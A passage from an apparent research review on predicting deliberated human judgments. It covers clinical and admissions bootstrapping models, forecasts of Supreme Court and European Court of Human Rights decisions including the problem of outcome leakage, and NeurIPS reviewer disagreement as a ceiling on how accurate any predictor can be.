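Suppose that R_e is 0.6, R_s is 0.7, G is 0.9 and C is zero. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38, and the model's is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. G is 0.9 for both, so the model's advantage comes entirely from removing the judge's inconsistency.

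Goldberg attributed that inconsistency to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, which lead clinicians to rate the same profile differently on different days. This random variation can only lower the correlation between their ratings and the truth.

R_s also falls for another reason, though. A clinician may reliably use the cues in a way that no weighted sum can express, for example by treating a high score on one scale as alarming only when another score is low. If that habit tracks the truth, it contributes to C, and the model loses it. Subtracting the judge's accuracy from the model's shows the trade:

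r_m − r_a = G × R_e × (1 − R_s) − C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

With the numbers above, the first part is 0.16 and the second is 0.57 × C, so the judge would win if C were above about 0.28.

The typical psychologist in Goldberg's data had a G of 0.68, an R_e of 0.46, an R_s of 0.77 and a C of 0.08. Removing the inconsistency therefore raised the correlation with the outcome by about 0.07, but losing the unmodelled skill lowered it by about 0.05, so the equations were only slightly more accurate than the psychologists.

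The average of all 29 psychologists was more accurate than the typical equation, and fitting an equation to that average did not improve it. The average already had a consistency of 0.89, because averaging had cancelled much of the individual noise, and its C was 0.13. Replacing it with an equation would add about 0.04 to accuracy by removing the remaining noise, but subtract about 0.05 by also removing the valid judgment that C measures. The same should hold for any large panel whose members judge separately, so we shouldn't expect a predictor of the panel's verdicts to be more accurate than the panel.

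Modelling the group average can still save time. The model scored 0.33, better than the typical psychologist's 0.28, and once fitted it needs no more input from clinicians. When clinicians' time is scarce, Goldberg suggested modelling either the group average or the person who agrees with it most. Modelling the best individual would have been better still, but he found no reliable way to identify that person without outcome data. Consistency was unrelated to accuracy, and the psychologists who agreed least with the group produced either the best equations or the worst.

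### An admissions committee, and weights chosen at random

Robyn Dawes applied the method to a committee that selected graduate students. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, list his data as 111 judgments based on four cues, with the faculty's later ratings of the students as the outcome. They calculated that the model's correlation with those ratings was 0.06 higher than the committee's.

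*A case study of graduate admissions* (Dawes, 1971) also reported that two of the conventional variables, each used alone, predicted better than the committee did. Committee members believed they were picking up other important qualities, which they could describe only vaguely. Dawes concluded that trying to assess those qualities made their judgments worse.

The comparison probably makes the committee look weaker than it was. Faculty could rate only students who enrolled, and the committee had already rejected the applicants it considered weakest. Its ratings of the enrolled students would have covered a narrow range, which lowers their correlation with any outcome. The outcome was also a human judgment, so the study measured how well one group of academics could predict another group's judgments.

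Dawes later found evidence against the most natural explanation of his own result, that the model works because it applies the expert's policy consistently. That explanation implies that the expert's weights matter. In 1974, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared human judges with equations whose weights were random, except that each cue counted in a sensible direction. These equations also beat the judges, and equations that weighted every cue equally did better still on new cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) defended such equations for practical decisions. In one example, equal weights were used to help choose a bullet for the Denver police.

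Equal weights do well because cues that point in the same direction tend to be correlated. If two test scores correlate at 0.5, a total that weights them equally correlates at 0.96 with a total that counts the first score three times as heavily as the second. Most sets of weights with the right signs therefore rank people in nearly the same order, and the expert's particular weights add little.

Goldberg's data contain a similar case. His formula adds three MMPI scales and subtracts two others, all with equal weight. It scored 0.44, higher than any of the 29 models of psychologists. But it was an actuarial formula developed using known diagnoses, which a team without outcomes would not have.

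An expert may therefore contribute little beyond knowing which cues to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. That knowledge is still useful, but a researcher could get it by asking the expert a few questions, without fitting a model to hundreds of past decisions. The finding applies to predicting outcomes, which is a different task from predicting the expert's own verdicts. A regression fitted to those verdicts will by construction match them at least as closely as equal weights do on the cases used for fitting, though it could lose that advantage on new cases if there were very few verdicts to fit.

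### How far the result generalises

*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) combined results from earlier studies with assumptions about how the terms of the lens model usually relate, and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. On Camerer's account, people could use it without checking that it works when outcomes are missing or vague. He also compared it with equal weighting but did not establish general conditions under which one beats the other, so the objection from Dawes and Corrigan's work remained.

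Kaufmann and Wittmann count eight tasks in Armstrong's review in which the models were more accurate than the experts, two in which they were equally accurate and one in which they were less accurate. Armstrong also reports three studies in which bootstrapping improved production decisions in companies.

The largest collection of evidence is *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth of studies that reported the terms of the lens model. The 2007 working paper covered 259 sets of conditions from 78 papers, with nearly 320,000 individual judgments, and the 2008 journal version covers 249 sets. In the working paper, the judges' average accuracy was 0.55 and the models' was 0.64. Average consistency was 0.80 and average C only 0.05, so the models generally removed more noise than skill.

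The average doesn't show the large difference between novices and experts. A later meta-analysis by Kaufmann and Wittmann found the same pattern in 35 studies. It excluded studies in which judges received feedback or a chance to learn, to keep conditions close to real working life. The table shows how much the model's correlation with the outcome exceeded the judge's.

| | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and Wittmann |
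|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Novices | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Experts | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the unmodelled skill, C, averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Experts seem to know things that a weighted sum of the researcher's cues does not capture, and this nearly cancels the benefit of consistency. Kaufmann and Wittmann, however, found no clear evidence that expertise matters. Their confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.10 for experts and from 0.03 to 0.20 for novices. The two collections share some studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

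A gain of 0.01 could easily be zero in practice. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy as G × R_e from published averages, and note that only a test on new cases can establish that accuracy. In Goldberg's study, the average gain shrank from 0.03 to 0.02 when he fitted the equations to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the others. A loss of that size would eliminate the experts' gain in the larger dataset.

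Models also gained more when the outcome was easy to predict from the cues, when the judges were inconsistent, when the cues overlapped little, and when the researchers gave the judges the cues as numbers. The gain was 0.10 when judges received the cues as numbers and 0.05 when they had to find or estimate the cues themselves.

Results vary widely by task. The model did better in 42 of Kaufmann and Wittmann's 52 tasks. It did worse at predicting the success of life insurance salesmen and at estimating IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests, where clinicians were ahead by 0.14 and 0.17 in two versions of the task. Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar distortions, which raised the average gain to 0.23. That figure estimates the gain with near-perfect measurement. With actual ratings and test scores, the gain is likely to be closer to 0.07.

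### What the equation loses and what it copies

An equation can use only its inputs. Suppose an applicant's grades collapsed for one semester because of a serious illness, and a referee mentions it in a letter. A committee member who reads the letter can allow for the illness, but an equation built on four numbers cannot. Adding a fifth number for illness would hardly help, because the next exception will have a different cause. Such facts are rare, so they have little effect on an average correlation, but they can be decisive in the cases where they occur. They contribute to C, which was 0.13 where judges found their own cues and 0.03 where the researchers supplied them.

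The equation also reproduces the expert's systematic errors. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that judges who share a misconception about a piece of information will pass it on to the model. In the lens model, such a misconception lowers G, which is the same for judge and model. If a committee gives too much weight to the reputation of an applicant's college, the equation will do so for every applicant, whereas a tired or distracted committee would sometimes forget to. Pooling several judges doesn't help if they share the bias, as Resnick and colleagues argued about crowds of raters.

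A fitted equation makes a bias easier to find. Anybody can read and dispute the weight it gives to college reputation, whereas the committee could describe its extra considerations only vaguely.

### When the aim is to match the expert

Every comparison so far has measured the judge and the model against an outcome. When the target is the overseer's verdict, the claim that a model can beat the judge has no direct meaning. The relevant measure is then how well the model reproduces the verdict, which is R_s in the lens model. In the worked example R_s is 0.7, and the model's correlation of 0.54 with the outcome does not matter here.

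Whether 0.7 is a good score depends on how consistent the judge is. If a judge rates the same cases twice and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.49, no predictor can be expected to correlate with either set at more than the square root of that, 0.7, so the equation is already at the ceiling. If the two sets correlate at 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9, and the equation is missing something stable in the judgment. Goldberg reports that, for many common clinical decisions, simple linear equations predicted judges about as well as the judges' own reliability allowed. Studies can only check this if they repeat cases. In one study from Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection, nine nuclear medicine physicians judged 280 patient profiles, 60 of them repeats.

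A gap between the prediction and the overseer's verdict matters much less when the verdict was noisy than when the overseer noticed something the predictor missed. If the overseer gave a harsh rating because of a bad afternoon, a predictor that returns the usual rating is closer to what the overseer would say on reflection. If the rating was harsh because of a detail outside the predictor's inputs, the predictor is wrong. The gap looks the same in both cases. A team can tell them apart by sending the cases with the largest gaps for fresh deliberation by people who have not seen the first verdict or the prediction. If the new verdict moves towards the prediction, the first was probably noisy, and if it stays close to the first verdict, the predictor lacks an input.

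The lens model can also be applied with a slow verdict in place of the outcome and fast judgments in place of the expert's ratings. An equation fitted to one person's fast judgments might then predict the slow verdict better than the judgments themselves do, because it removes their noise. The closest evidence is thin, since only four of Kaufmann and Wittmann's 52 tasks used somebody's judgment as the standard. In one, 13 physicians rated the severity of heart failure and the standard was another physician's opinion. In another, 40 general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant and the standard was the judgment of an expert on the guidelines. The model gained 0.08 in the first and lost 0.05 in the second. Across the four tasks the average gain was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, so the true effect could be a large improvement or a large loss.

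## Predicting the decisions of courts

Courts produce more slow judgments than Ought could collect. Judges read the parties' arguments, deliberate for weeks or months and publish their decisions, so researchers can gather thousands of verdicts without paying anyone to reach them. These studies try to predict the verdict itself, which is also what an overseer would want predicted.

### One term of the US Supreme Court

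Nearly every case before the US Supreme Court comes from a lower court, and the justices usually affirm or reverse that court's ruling. In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004) forecast the result of every case argued in the term that began in October 2002. They collected two sets of forecasts before oral argument, when the justices question the lawyers. One set came from a statistical model that used general characteristics of each case and ignored its specific facts and law. The other came from legal specialists, three per case according to the project's page at Washington University in St. Louis. *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions* (Epstein, 2004) describes them as appellate lawyers and legal scholars with expertise in particular areas of law.

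The model predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly and the experts 59.1%. But *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) reports that the Court reversed in 63% of cases over 35 recent terms. If the 2002 term was typical, always guessing reversal would have beaten the experts, and the model would have beaten that guess by about 12 points. A term also contains fewer than a hundred cases, so chance alone could move the model's score by about ten points either way.

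The experts did slightly better than the model at predicting how individual justices would vote. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, attribute the model's success at predicting outcomes largely to the five most conservative justices, including Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote was often decisive. The experts did best on the justices at the ideological extremes and had trouble with the centre. A mistake about a justice at the extremes seldom changes the predicted outcome, while a mistake about O'Connor often does, so a forecaster can predict more votes correctly than another but fewer outcomes.

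The experts had trouble with closely divided cases, but they also mispredicted 34.7% of the term's unanimous outcomes (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2011, *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes*). Political differences among the justices cannot explain a unanimous result, and one might expect legal knowledge to help most in these cases.

The team did not repeat the expert panel the next year. Washington University in St. Louis' *Supreme Court decisions predicted by online computer program* attributes this mostly to the cost and complexity of finding panelists and gathering their predictions. The model was inexpensive to run again.

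### Two centuries of decisions

The 2002 model worked only for the nine justices who sat together from 1994 to 2005. Katz and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any term. They used a database in which specialists have coded each case on up to 240 variables, such as the issue, the parties and the lower court. Their model was a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random portions of the data and averages their predictions. For each term from 1816 to 2015, they trained the model only on earlier terms and used it to predict every justice's vote. They took the majority of the predicted votes as the predicted outcome.

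Over about 28,000 cases, the model predicted 70.2% of the outcomes and 71.9% of the individual votes correctly. Adding up the votes did not improve accuracy, evidently because the errors are not independent. If they were, a majority of nine predictions, each 72% accurate, would be right about a unanimous case more than 90% of the time. The model uses the same facts about a case for all nine justices, so when those facts lead to a wrong prediction, it tends to be wrong about several votes at once.

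Always guessing reversal, as lawyers often recommend, does worse than a coin flip since 1816, because only 40% of outcomes were reversals. Katz and colleagues built a stronger baseline, which guesses whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten terms and was right 67.5% of the time. Their model, with all its variables and long memory, beat this baseline by 2.7 percentage points over the whole period and by nearly five over the past century. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, because the team chose the ten-term window with hindsight.

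Under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005, the model's performance also dipped relative to both the ten-term baseline and the rule of always guessing reversal. Katz and colleagues could not tell whether the Court had changed systematically, but the Roberts Court seemed less predictable than the Courts just before it.

The claim that the model used only information available before the decision needs two qualifications. First, one input is the time between argument and decision, which helps prediction because the quickest decisions are nearly always unanimous. That time isn't known until the case is decided, so a forecast made on the day of the argument would have less information than the model had in the historical test. Second, specialists code the database shortly after each case ends, when they know who won. Hindsight could hardly affect most variables, such as the court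 of origin, but it could more easily affect which of 384 issue codes they choose.

### When the court writes the description of the case

Few courts have a database like the Supreme Court's, so most researchers work from text. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) used 584 judgments from that court, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgments concerned the Convention's articles on torture, fair trial and private life. For each article, the team chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would score 50%. They counted the most frequent phrases of one to four words in each text and trained a classifier that gives every phrase a weight for or against a violation. It was right 79% of the time on average.

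The section of each judgment called "the facts" predicted the outcome best. Aletras and colleagues took this as support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to formal legal rules. They acknowledged a simpler explanation, that the court wrote the facts section after reaching its decision and might have shaped the text to fit. They suggested that this effect was small because the Strasbourg court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, it must appear impartial, and the parties seldom dispute its account. But they still called the published facts a sometimes crude proxy for the applications and briefs, which they could not get.

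*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) explains why the facts stated in a judgment fail as a proxy for what was known before the decision. Each side changes its account in response to the other's, and witnesses may say something different at the hearing from what they said before. The judges then decide which version they believe and leave out anything irrelevant to the rules they apply. The stated facts are therefore partly a product of the decision, and a phrase such as "claimant failed to" comes close to stating the verdict.

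In this respect, the model is like someone predicting a match result from a report with the final score cut out. Holding back some judgments for testing does not expose the problem, because those judgments contain the same clues.

### Three tasks under one name

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, separate three tasks that researchers had all been calling prediction:

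- *Outcome identification* means finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment. It is useful for statistics, for example on how many eviction cases end with the tenant's eviction.
- *Outcome-based judgment categorisation* means sorting published judgments by result, using the text that remains once someone has removed the verdict. Aletras and colleagues did this.
- *Outcome forecasting* means predicting a verdict from material that existed before the court reached it.

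An overseer's predictor has to forecast decisions before they are made. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that 12 of them, about 7%, used data suitable for forecasting. Only seven of those 12 worked from text.

For some applications, the Strasbourg court publishes a summary and a list of questions to the government, often years before judgment. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues (2021) trained the same models twice on the same cases, once on the facts from the final judgments and once on these early documents. In each test, the models learned from earlier years and predicted the next year's verdicts. The scores below are macro F-scores for a neural network called H-BERT. For each outcome, the F-score combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right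 with the share of cases with that outcome that it found. The macro F-score is the average over the two outcomes. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Year of the verdicts | Facts from the judgment | Documents published beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Except in 2020, the neural network scored 0.16 to 0.28 lower when forecasting from the early documents than when reading the judgments. The simplest model, which weights phrases much as Aletras and colleagues' model did, scored 0.75 to 0.79 on the judgments and 0.64 to 0.66 on the early documents. The neural network therefore did better than the simplest model only when it could read the court's own account. We would expect this if much of its advantage came from finding traces of the verdict.

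The forecasts look even weaker when measured by accuracy. In 2019 the court found a violation in 58% of the test cases, and the best forecasting model was right in 67%. In 2020 the court found a violation in 67%, and the best model was right in 65%, slightly worse than always answering "violation". Some of that shortfall comes from the training data, which the team had balanced between the two outcomes, so the models could not learn that violations were more common.

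Leakage accounts for only part of the difference. The early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also draws on the government's reply, which judges properly take into account. When Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues shortened the judgments' facts to the length of the summaries, the phrase counter did about as well as before, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference. The experiment can't separate the effect of the missing reply from that of the court's hindsight.

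### Signals that arrive before the verdict

Medvedeva and McBride collected results from studies whose inputs existed before the courts' decisions. For example, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) based their predictions on the complaints that open US class actions.

| What the model used | Court | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coded case variables | US Supreme Court | 70% |
| Coded variables and the oral argument | US Supreme Court | 74% |
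| The plaintiff's complaint | US class actions | 67% |
| The court's early summary | European Court of Human Rights | 65–68% |

The justices' questions at oral argument are the closest thing in this literature to a fast judgment by the people who later make the slow one. Using them seems to improve predictions by about four points, but that figure comes from comparing different teams' models, so part of the improvement could come from the modelling.

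Lower-court rulings are a different kind of signal because they are slow judgments by other people. Used alone, they have predicted the results of appeals poorly. A model of German tax appeals had an F-score of 0.57, and in Brazil, predictions of appeals had a correlation of 0.37 with the results. An appeal judge can easily read the lower court's ruling, but a case is often worth appealing because somebody thinks that ruling is wrong.

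An experiment outside the courts gives the clearest measurement of what a quick human look adds. Branting and colleagues, whose work Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues describe, tried to predict which complaints of misconduct by attorneys a US bar association would investigate. Models given the text of the complaint reached an F-score of at most 0.52. Adding details such as the attorney's history raised the score to 0.55, and adding the allegation codes that intake staff assign raised it to 0.70. But staff who expect a complaint to go further may code it accordingly, in which case the code is partly an early version of the decision.

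Some added variables are less plausible predictors. One team reached 79% accuracy in predicting Supreme Court decisions by including weather and news trends. These may influence judges, but a researcher who tries enough unrelated variables will find some that happen to fit past decisions.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's algorithm predicted one justice's vote from the other justices' votes and the record of who had sided with whom. It used no information about the law or the case, yet it was more accurate than the legal experts and than algorithms that considered the content of the cases. Katz and colleagues object that this is not a forecast, because nobody knows the other votes before the decision. The method could still save time for an overseer panel. A team could have three of nine members deliberate, then use their judgments to predict those of the other six, provided that the members differ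 in stable ways, which Ought's volunteers did not.

### When the court changes

Katz and colleagues ask how much of the past is useful for predicting the Supreme Court's future decisions. A baseline that predicts the most common outcome in the Court's whole history still predicts that the modern Court will affirm. At the current number of cases a year, it would take several decades of unanimous reversals to change that prediction. A baseline that uses only the last ten terms adapts much faster, and ten terms was nearly the best window length for predicting outcomes.

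Justices retire, their views shift and norms change. The Court decided about 150 cases a term between 1950 and 1990, and fewer than 90 a term between 1990 and 2015. To allow for such changes, the team added five trees to its random forest at the start of every term and built a completely new forest whenever a justice joined or left. The rebuilding rule works because changes in the Court's membership are public. If an overseer becomes stricter about medical advice after reading a troubling news story, the team training a model on that overseer's judgments gets no such notice that it should retrain.

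Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) classified judgments of the European Court of Human Rights with 75% accuracy on average. When they trained only on earlier cases and tested on later ones, accuracy fell to 58–68%. The models still read text written by the court itself, so this drop is in addition to the one caused by using documents written before the judgment. New legal interpretations are a likely cause of the drop over time, though training only on earlier cases also leaves less data.

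A model given only the judges' surnames reached 65% accuracy. This may be because the outcome depends heavily on which judges hear the case, or because the surnames indicate the country or period of the case. Either way, a model that relies on surnames loses its ability to predict decisions when those judges leave.

A model's score can also fall sharply for no apparent reason. H-BERT's score on the judgments fell from 0.92 to 0.56 in a year (see the 2020 row of the earlier table), although its training set had grown. Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues compared the length of the cases, the vocabulary, the mix of states and the court's policies with those of earlier years and found nothing to explain the drop. They noticed it only because the court had published 509 new verdicts to check the predictions against. An overseer who has handed most decisions to a predictor would need an audit sample,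 a set of cases that people still judge, to detect such a drop.

The Groningen researchers who did several of these studies also ran a live test. University of Groningen's *Computer predicts court decisions* (2020) announced Juri Says, a website that forecasts Strasbourg verdicts and updates its model every month. It had predicted 73% of the previous year's verdicts correctly. A live forecast can't draw on the verdict it predicts, and the monthly score would quickly reveal drift. But 73% means little without the share of verdicts that found a violation in the same months.

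### Language models in 2026

Language models introduce a second kind of leak, because text from the internet used to train them may include the judgment or a newspaper's account of it. Testing a model on a document written before the verdict therefore doesn't guarantee a fair test. For a true forecast, the case description must predate the decision, and the decision must come after the model was trained.

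*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One judgment often settles several claims, so the study treated each of its 33,158 claims separately and had models predict the result as a win, a loss or something else. The models received a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, which language models had extracted from the published judgment. Law PhD students specialising in employment law made predictions from the same material. Experts read the full judgments to determine the correct results for a test set of 1,128 claims.

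The best classifier, a simple one that weights three-word phrases, had a macro F-score of 0.62. The human specialists scored about 0.51. DeepSeek's language model scored 0.47 with instructions alone and 0.54 when the prompt included five solved examples. The comparison favors the classifier, which had learned from over 32,000 claims.

Watson and colleagues then checked for language in the claims that gave away the result. Annotators had marked about a quarter of the test claims as containing such language, and nearly all the models did better on those. The team also had DeepSeek review the 5,000 phrases the classifier used, and it flagged 200 that might disclose the result.

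| What the classifier could use | Macro F-score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 0.561 |
| All phrases in training, suspect ones removed in testing | 0.609 |
| Suspect phrases removed before training | 0.616 |

With only 4% of its phrases, the classifier still beat the human specialists. Watson and colleagues conclude from the last row, where the score hardly moved, that useful signal remains once the leaks are gone. That depends on how well DeepSeek found the leaks, and the checks on that were poor. On a sample of 30 phrases, two legal reviewers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and DeepSeek agreed with one of them, a law professor, only 53% of the time. DeepSeek flagged "unauthorised deduction from", for example, which describes a common kind of wage claim and would appear on the worker's own form. If the filter removed harmless phrases and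 missed revealing ones, the score would also drop only slightly. The test also did not exclude judgments that might have been in the training data of DeepSeek's model. Watson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and recommend further checks.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) examines benchmarks built from court registries in several countries, where the text given to the model sometimes contains the answer. The decisions are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, but they showed no sign of doing better on decisions from before their training than on later ones. This check is limited because only two of the models have published training cut-offs early enough to rule out training on any decision from 2025.

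*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a study of how to detect leaked knowledge when researchers test language models on past events, also uses US Supreme Court cases. It includes 100 cases from recent terms, with the forecast date set between oral argument and the decision. The model is supposed to use only information available by that date, but setting a date can't remove the ruling from a model trained on later data. The study treats court outcomes as the least sensitive to leaks of its three tasks, because rulings rest mostly on old precedents, existing statutes and the known philosophies of the judges. That is a good reason to think a model could forecast rulings without leaked knowledge, but it doesn't prevent a model from recalling a ruling it saw in training.

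Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions on forecasting questions in general. A model's forecasts may still benefit from knowledge of later events that its written reasoning leaves out. Reading the reasoning is therefore a poor check for leaks, so the study compares forecasting scores.

### From courts to an overseer

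The leak is the part of this literature most relevant to predicting deliberate judgments. Suppose a panel writes a paragraph on each case it decides, and a team trains a predictor on those paragraphs with the verdicts removed. The predictor will score well in testing, but in use it will receive raw requests that no panel has summarised, and its accuracy may fall as it did in Strasbourg. The team can avoid this by saving each case exactly as it arrives, before anyone deliberates. Court researchers can seldom do this because someone else keeps the files.

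Judges give reasons, and an overseer could too. Readers can use those reasons to check whether a verdict follows from stated principles or from something the judge would not defend. A predicted verdict comes without them. Bex and Prakken (2021) argue in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* that if predictions give a judge any useful information about an individual case, it comes from their explanations. The likely ground for refusal may matter more than a probability of 80% to an overseer deciding whether to trust a predicted "no".

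Precedent makes courts easier to predict than an ordinary panel, because judges try to treat like cases alike and to explain any departure. An overseer with no such duty may decide similar cases differently from one month to the next. But precedent also lets a single ruling change the answer to many later cases, and some rulings are much harder to forecast than others. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) distinguishes rulings that widen the scope of the law from rulings that narrow it. A leading model had an F-score of 75 out of 100 on the first kind of outcome and 10 on the second, which was worse than random. A team that reported only the first score would have missed this weakness. A model may likewise predict approvals well and refusals badly if overseers usually approve what an AI system does and refuse only for unusual reasons.

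The cases that reach judgment are also far from a random sample of disputes. In 2015 the Strasbourg court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits, according to Aletras and colleagues. It does not publish most of the rejections, so text models can't learn from them. A predictor that always answered "rejected" would be about 99% accurate but useless, while one trained only on the 891 judgments would have no examples of the weak applications that make up nearly all of the court's work. The Supreme Court receives thousands of petitions a year and picks fewer than a hundred, so 70% accuracy there applies only to a selected set of contested cases.

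Easy cases would probably raise a predictor's accuracy on an overseer's decisions, just as weak applications would in Strasbourg. That accuracy wouldn't show how well it predicts contested cases, where the court studies suggest a modest margin over the obvious guess. Researchers who study courts depend on what litigants bring and appeal, but a team working with an overseer can draw its audit sample from every incoming request, including those nobody would have thought to dispute.

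## Peer review and the reliability of deliberated verdicts

Courts almost never decide the same case twice, so nobody knows how often a second panel of judges would reach a different verdict. Without knowing this, it is hard to say whether predicting 70% of decisions correctly is good or poor. Machine-learning researchers have measured this kind of disagreement in their own peer review. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Each verdict is slow because several reviewers read the paper, the authors reply, the reviewers discuss it, and an area chair (a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers) helps decide.

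### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random for review by two committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random but split the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the expertise they needed. The area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but the reviewers did not. The committees finished reviewing 166 of the papers, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results.

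| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Together they made 87 acceptances, and in 43 of those the other committee rejected the paper. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 37.5%, and each would have rejected three quarters of the papers the other accepted. The committees therefore agreed more often than a lottery would, but not by a wide margin.

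People also cite a higher figure, 57%, for the share of accepted papers that a different committee would reject. It is Eric Price's estimate, which Computational Complexity's *The NIPS Experiment* (2014) reported soon after the conference. Price had to work from the conference's overall acceptance rate and inferred that the two committees had accepted about 16 of the same papers, when the true number was 22. The published figure of about half is also uncertain, because each committee accepted only slightly more than 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to 64%.

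The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on 882 papers. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%), compared with 35.1% expected by chance, and 50.6% of the papers one committee accepted were ones the other rejected. These results are close to those of the earlier experiment, although the field had grown a great deal in between. The analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

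Area chairs who explained the split decisions attributed 48% of them to the paper being borderline. Others reflected real disagreement about the work's value.

### What the scores predicted

Reviewers in 2014 scored each paper from 1 to 10. Cortes and Lawrence modelled the score that reviewer j gave paper i as

y = f + b + e

where f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is how generous reviewer j is in general, and e is that reviewer's particular opinion of this paper. Fitted to about 6,000 scores, the variances came out at 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. Once the model has corrected for generosity, half of the variation in scores is therefore opinion that other reviewers don't share.

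Seven years later they looked up the papers' citation counts and took the logarithm so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the average score had a correlation of 0.05 with citations, indistinguishable from zero. A separate yes-or-no rating of likely impact did slightly better, at 0.16. The best predictor was the reviewers' stated confidence, at 0.25, perhaps because clear writing makes reviewers more confident and attracts readers.

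Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Among these, the score correlated with citations at 0.22. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Accepted papers were selected using these same scores, which weakens any correlation with citations, as selection did for the graduate students in Dawes's study. Citations are also a crude measure of merit, and the reviewers were instructed to judge quality separately from impact. Still, a model trained on these scores is likely to reproduce the reviewers' idea of quality, which barely predicts later influence among accepted papers.

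### The accuracy ceiling

The committees' disagreement limits how well any model can predict one committee's decisions. Let p be the chance that a committee drawn at random from the pool of reviewers would accept a given paper. Two independent committees agree if both accept or both reject, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The best possible predictor would know p for every paper. It would name the likelier verdict and be right with probability m, the larger of p and 1 − p. Since agreement also equals m² + (1 − m)², solving for m gives

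m = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

An experiment measures only the average agreement over all papers, which was 74% in 2014. Different mixtures of easy and hard papers can produce the same average but give different ceilings.

- Suppose every paper is equally uncertain. Each then has an agreement of 0.74, and m is ½ × (1 + √0.48), or about 0.85. Every paper has a p of either 0.85 or 0.15, and the best predictor is right 85% of the time.
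- Suppose instead that some papers are coin flips and the rest are certain. The committees agree on all the certain papers and on half of the coin flips, so 52% of papers must be coin flips to bring agreement down to 74%. The predictor gets the certain 48% right and half of the other 52%, which makes 74%.

No mixture falls outside this range. m rises with agreement, but more and more slowly, so spreading the uncertainty unevenly across papers can only lower the average from 85%. The average cannot fall below the straight line that joins the coin flips to the certain papers, where accuracy equals agreement.

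Real papers probably fall in between. If paper quality and committee noise both follow bell curves, the 2014 table implies a ceiling of roughly 81%. However, the 95% confidence interval for disagreement in 2014 runs from 19.2% to 32.6%, so the ceiling could be between 67% and 89%. The larger 2021 experiment, with 77% agreement, gives a range of 77% to 87% for the ceiling.

The agreement rate between two panels, often called the human ceiling, is a lower bound on the highest agreement a predictor can reach with a panel. Because the second panel's verdicts are noisy, a good predictor that always picks the likelier verdict can agree with the first panel more often than the second panel does.

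Raw accuracy is also a poor measure here. The 2014 committees rejected 74% of their papers, so a program that rejected everything would agree with a committee as often as the two committees agreed with each other. Even the best possible predictor would match a committee only about 81% of the time, about seven points better than that program.

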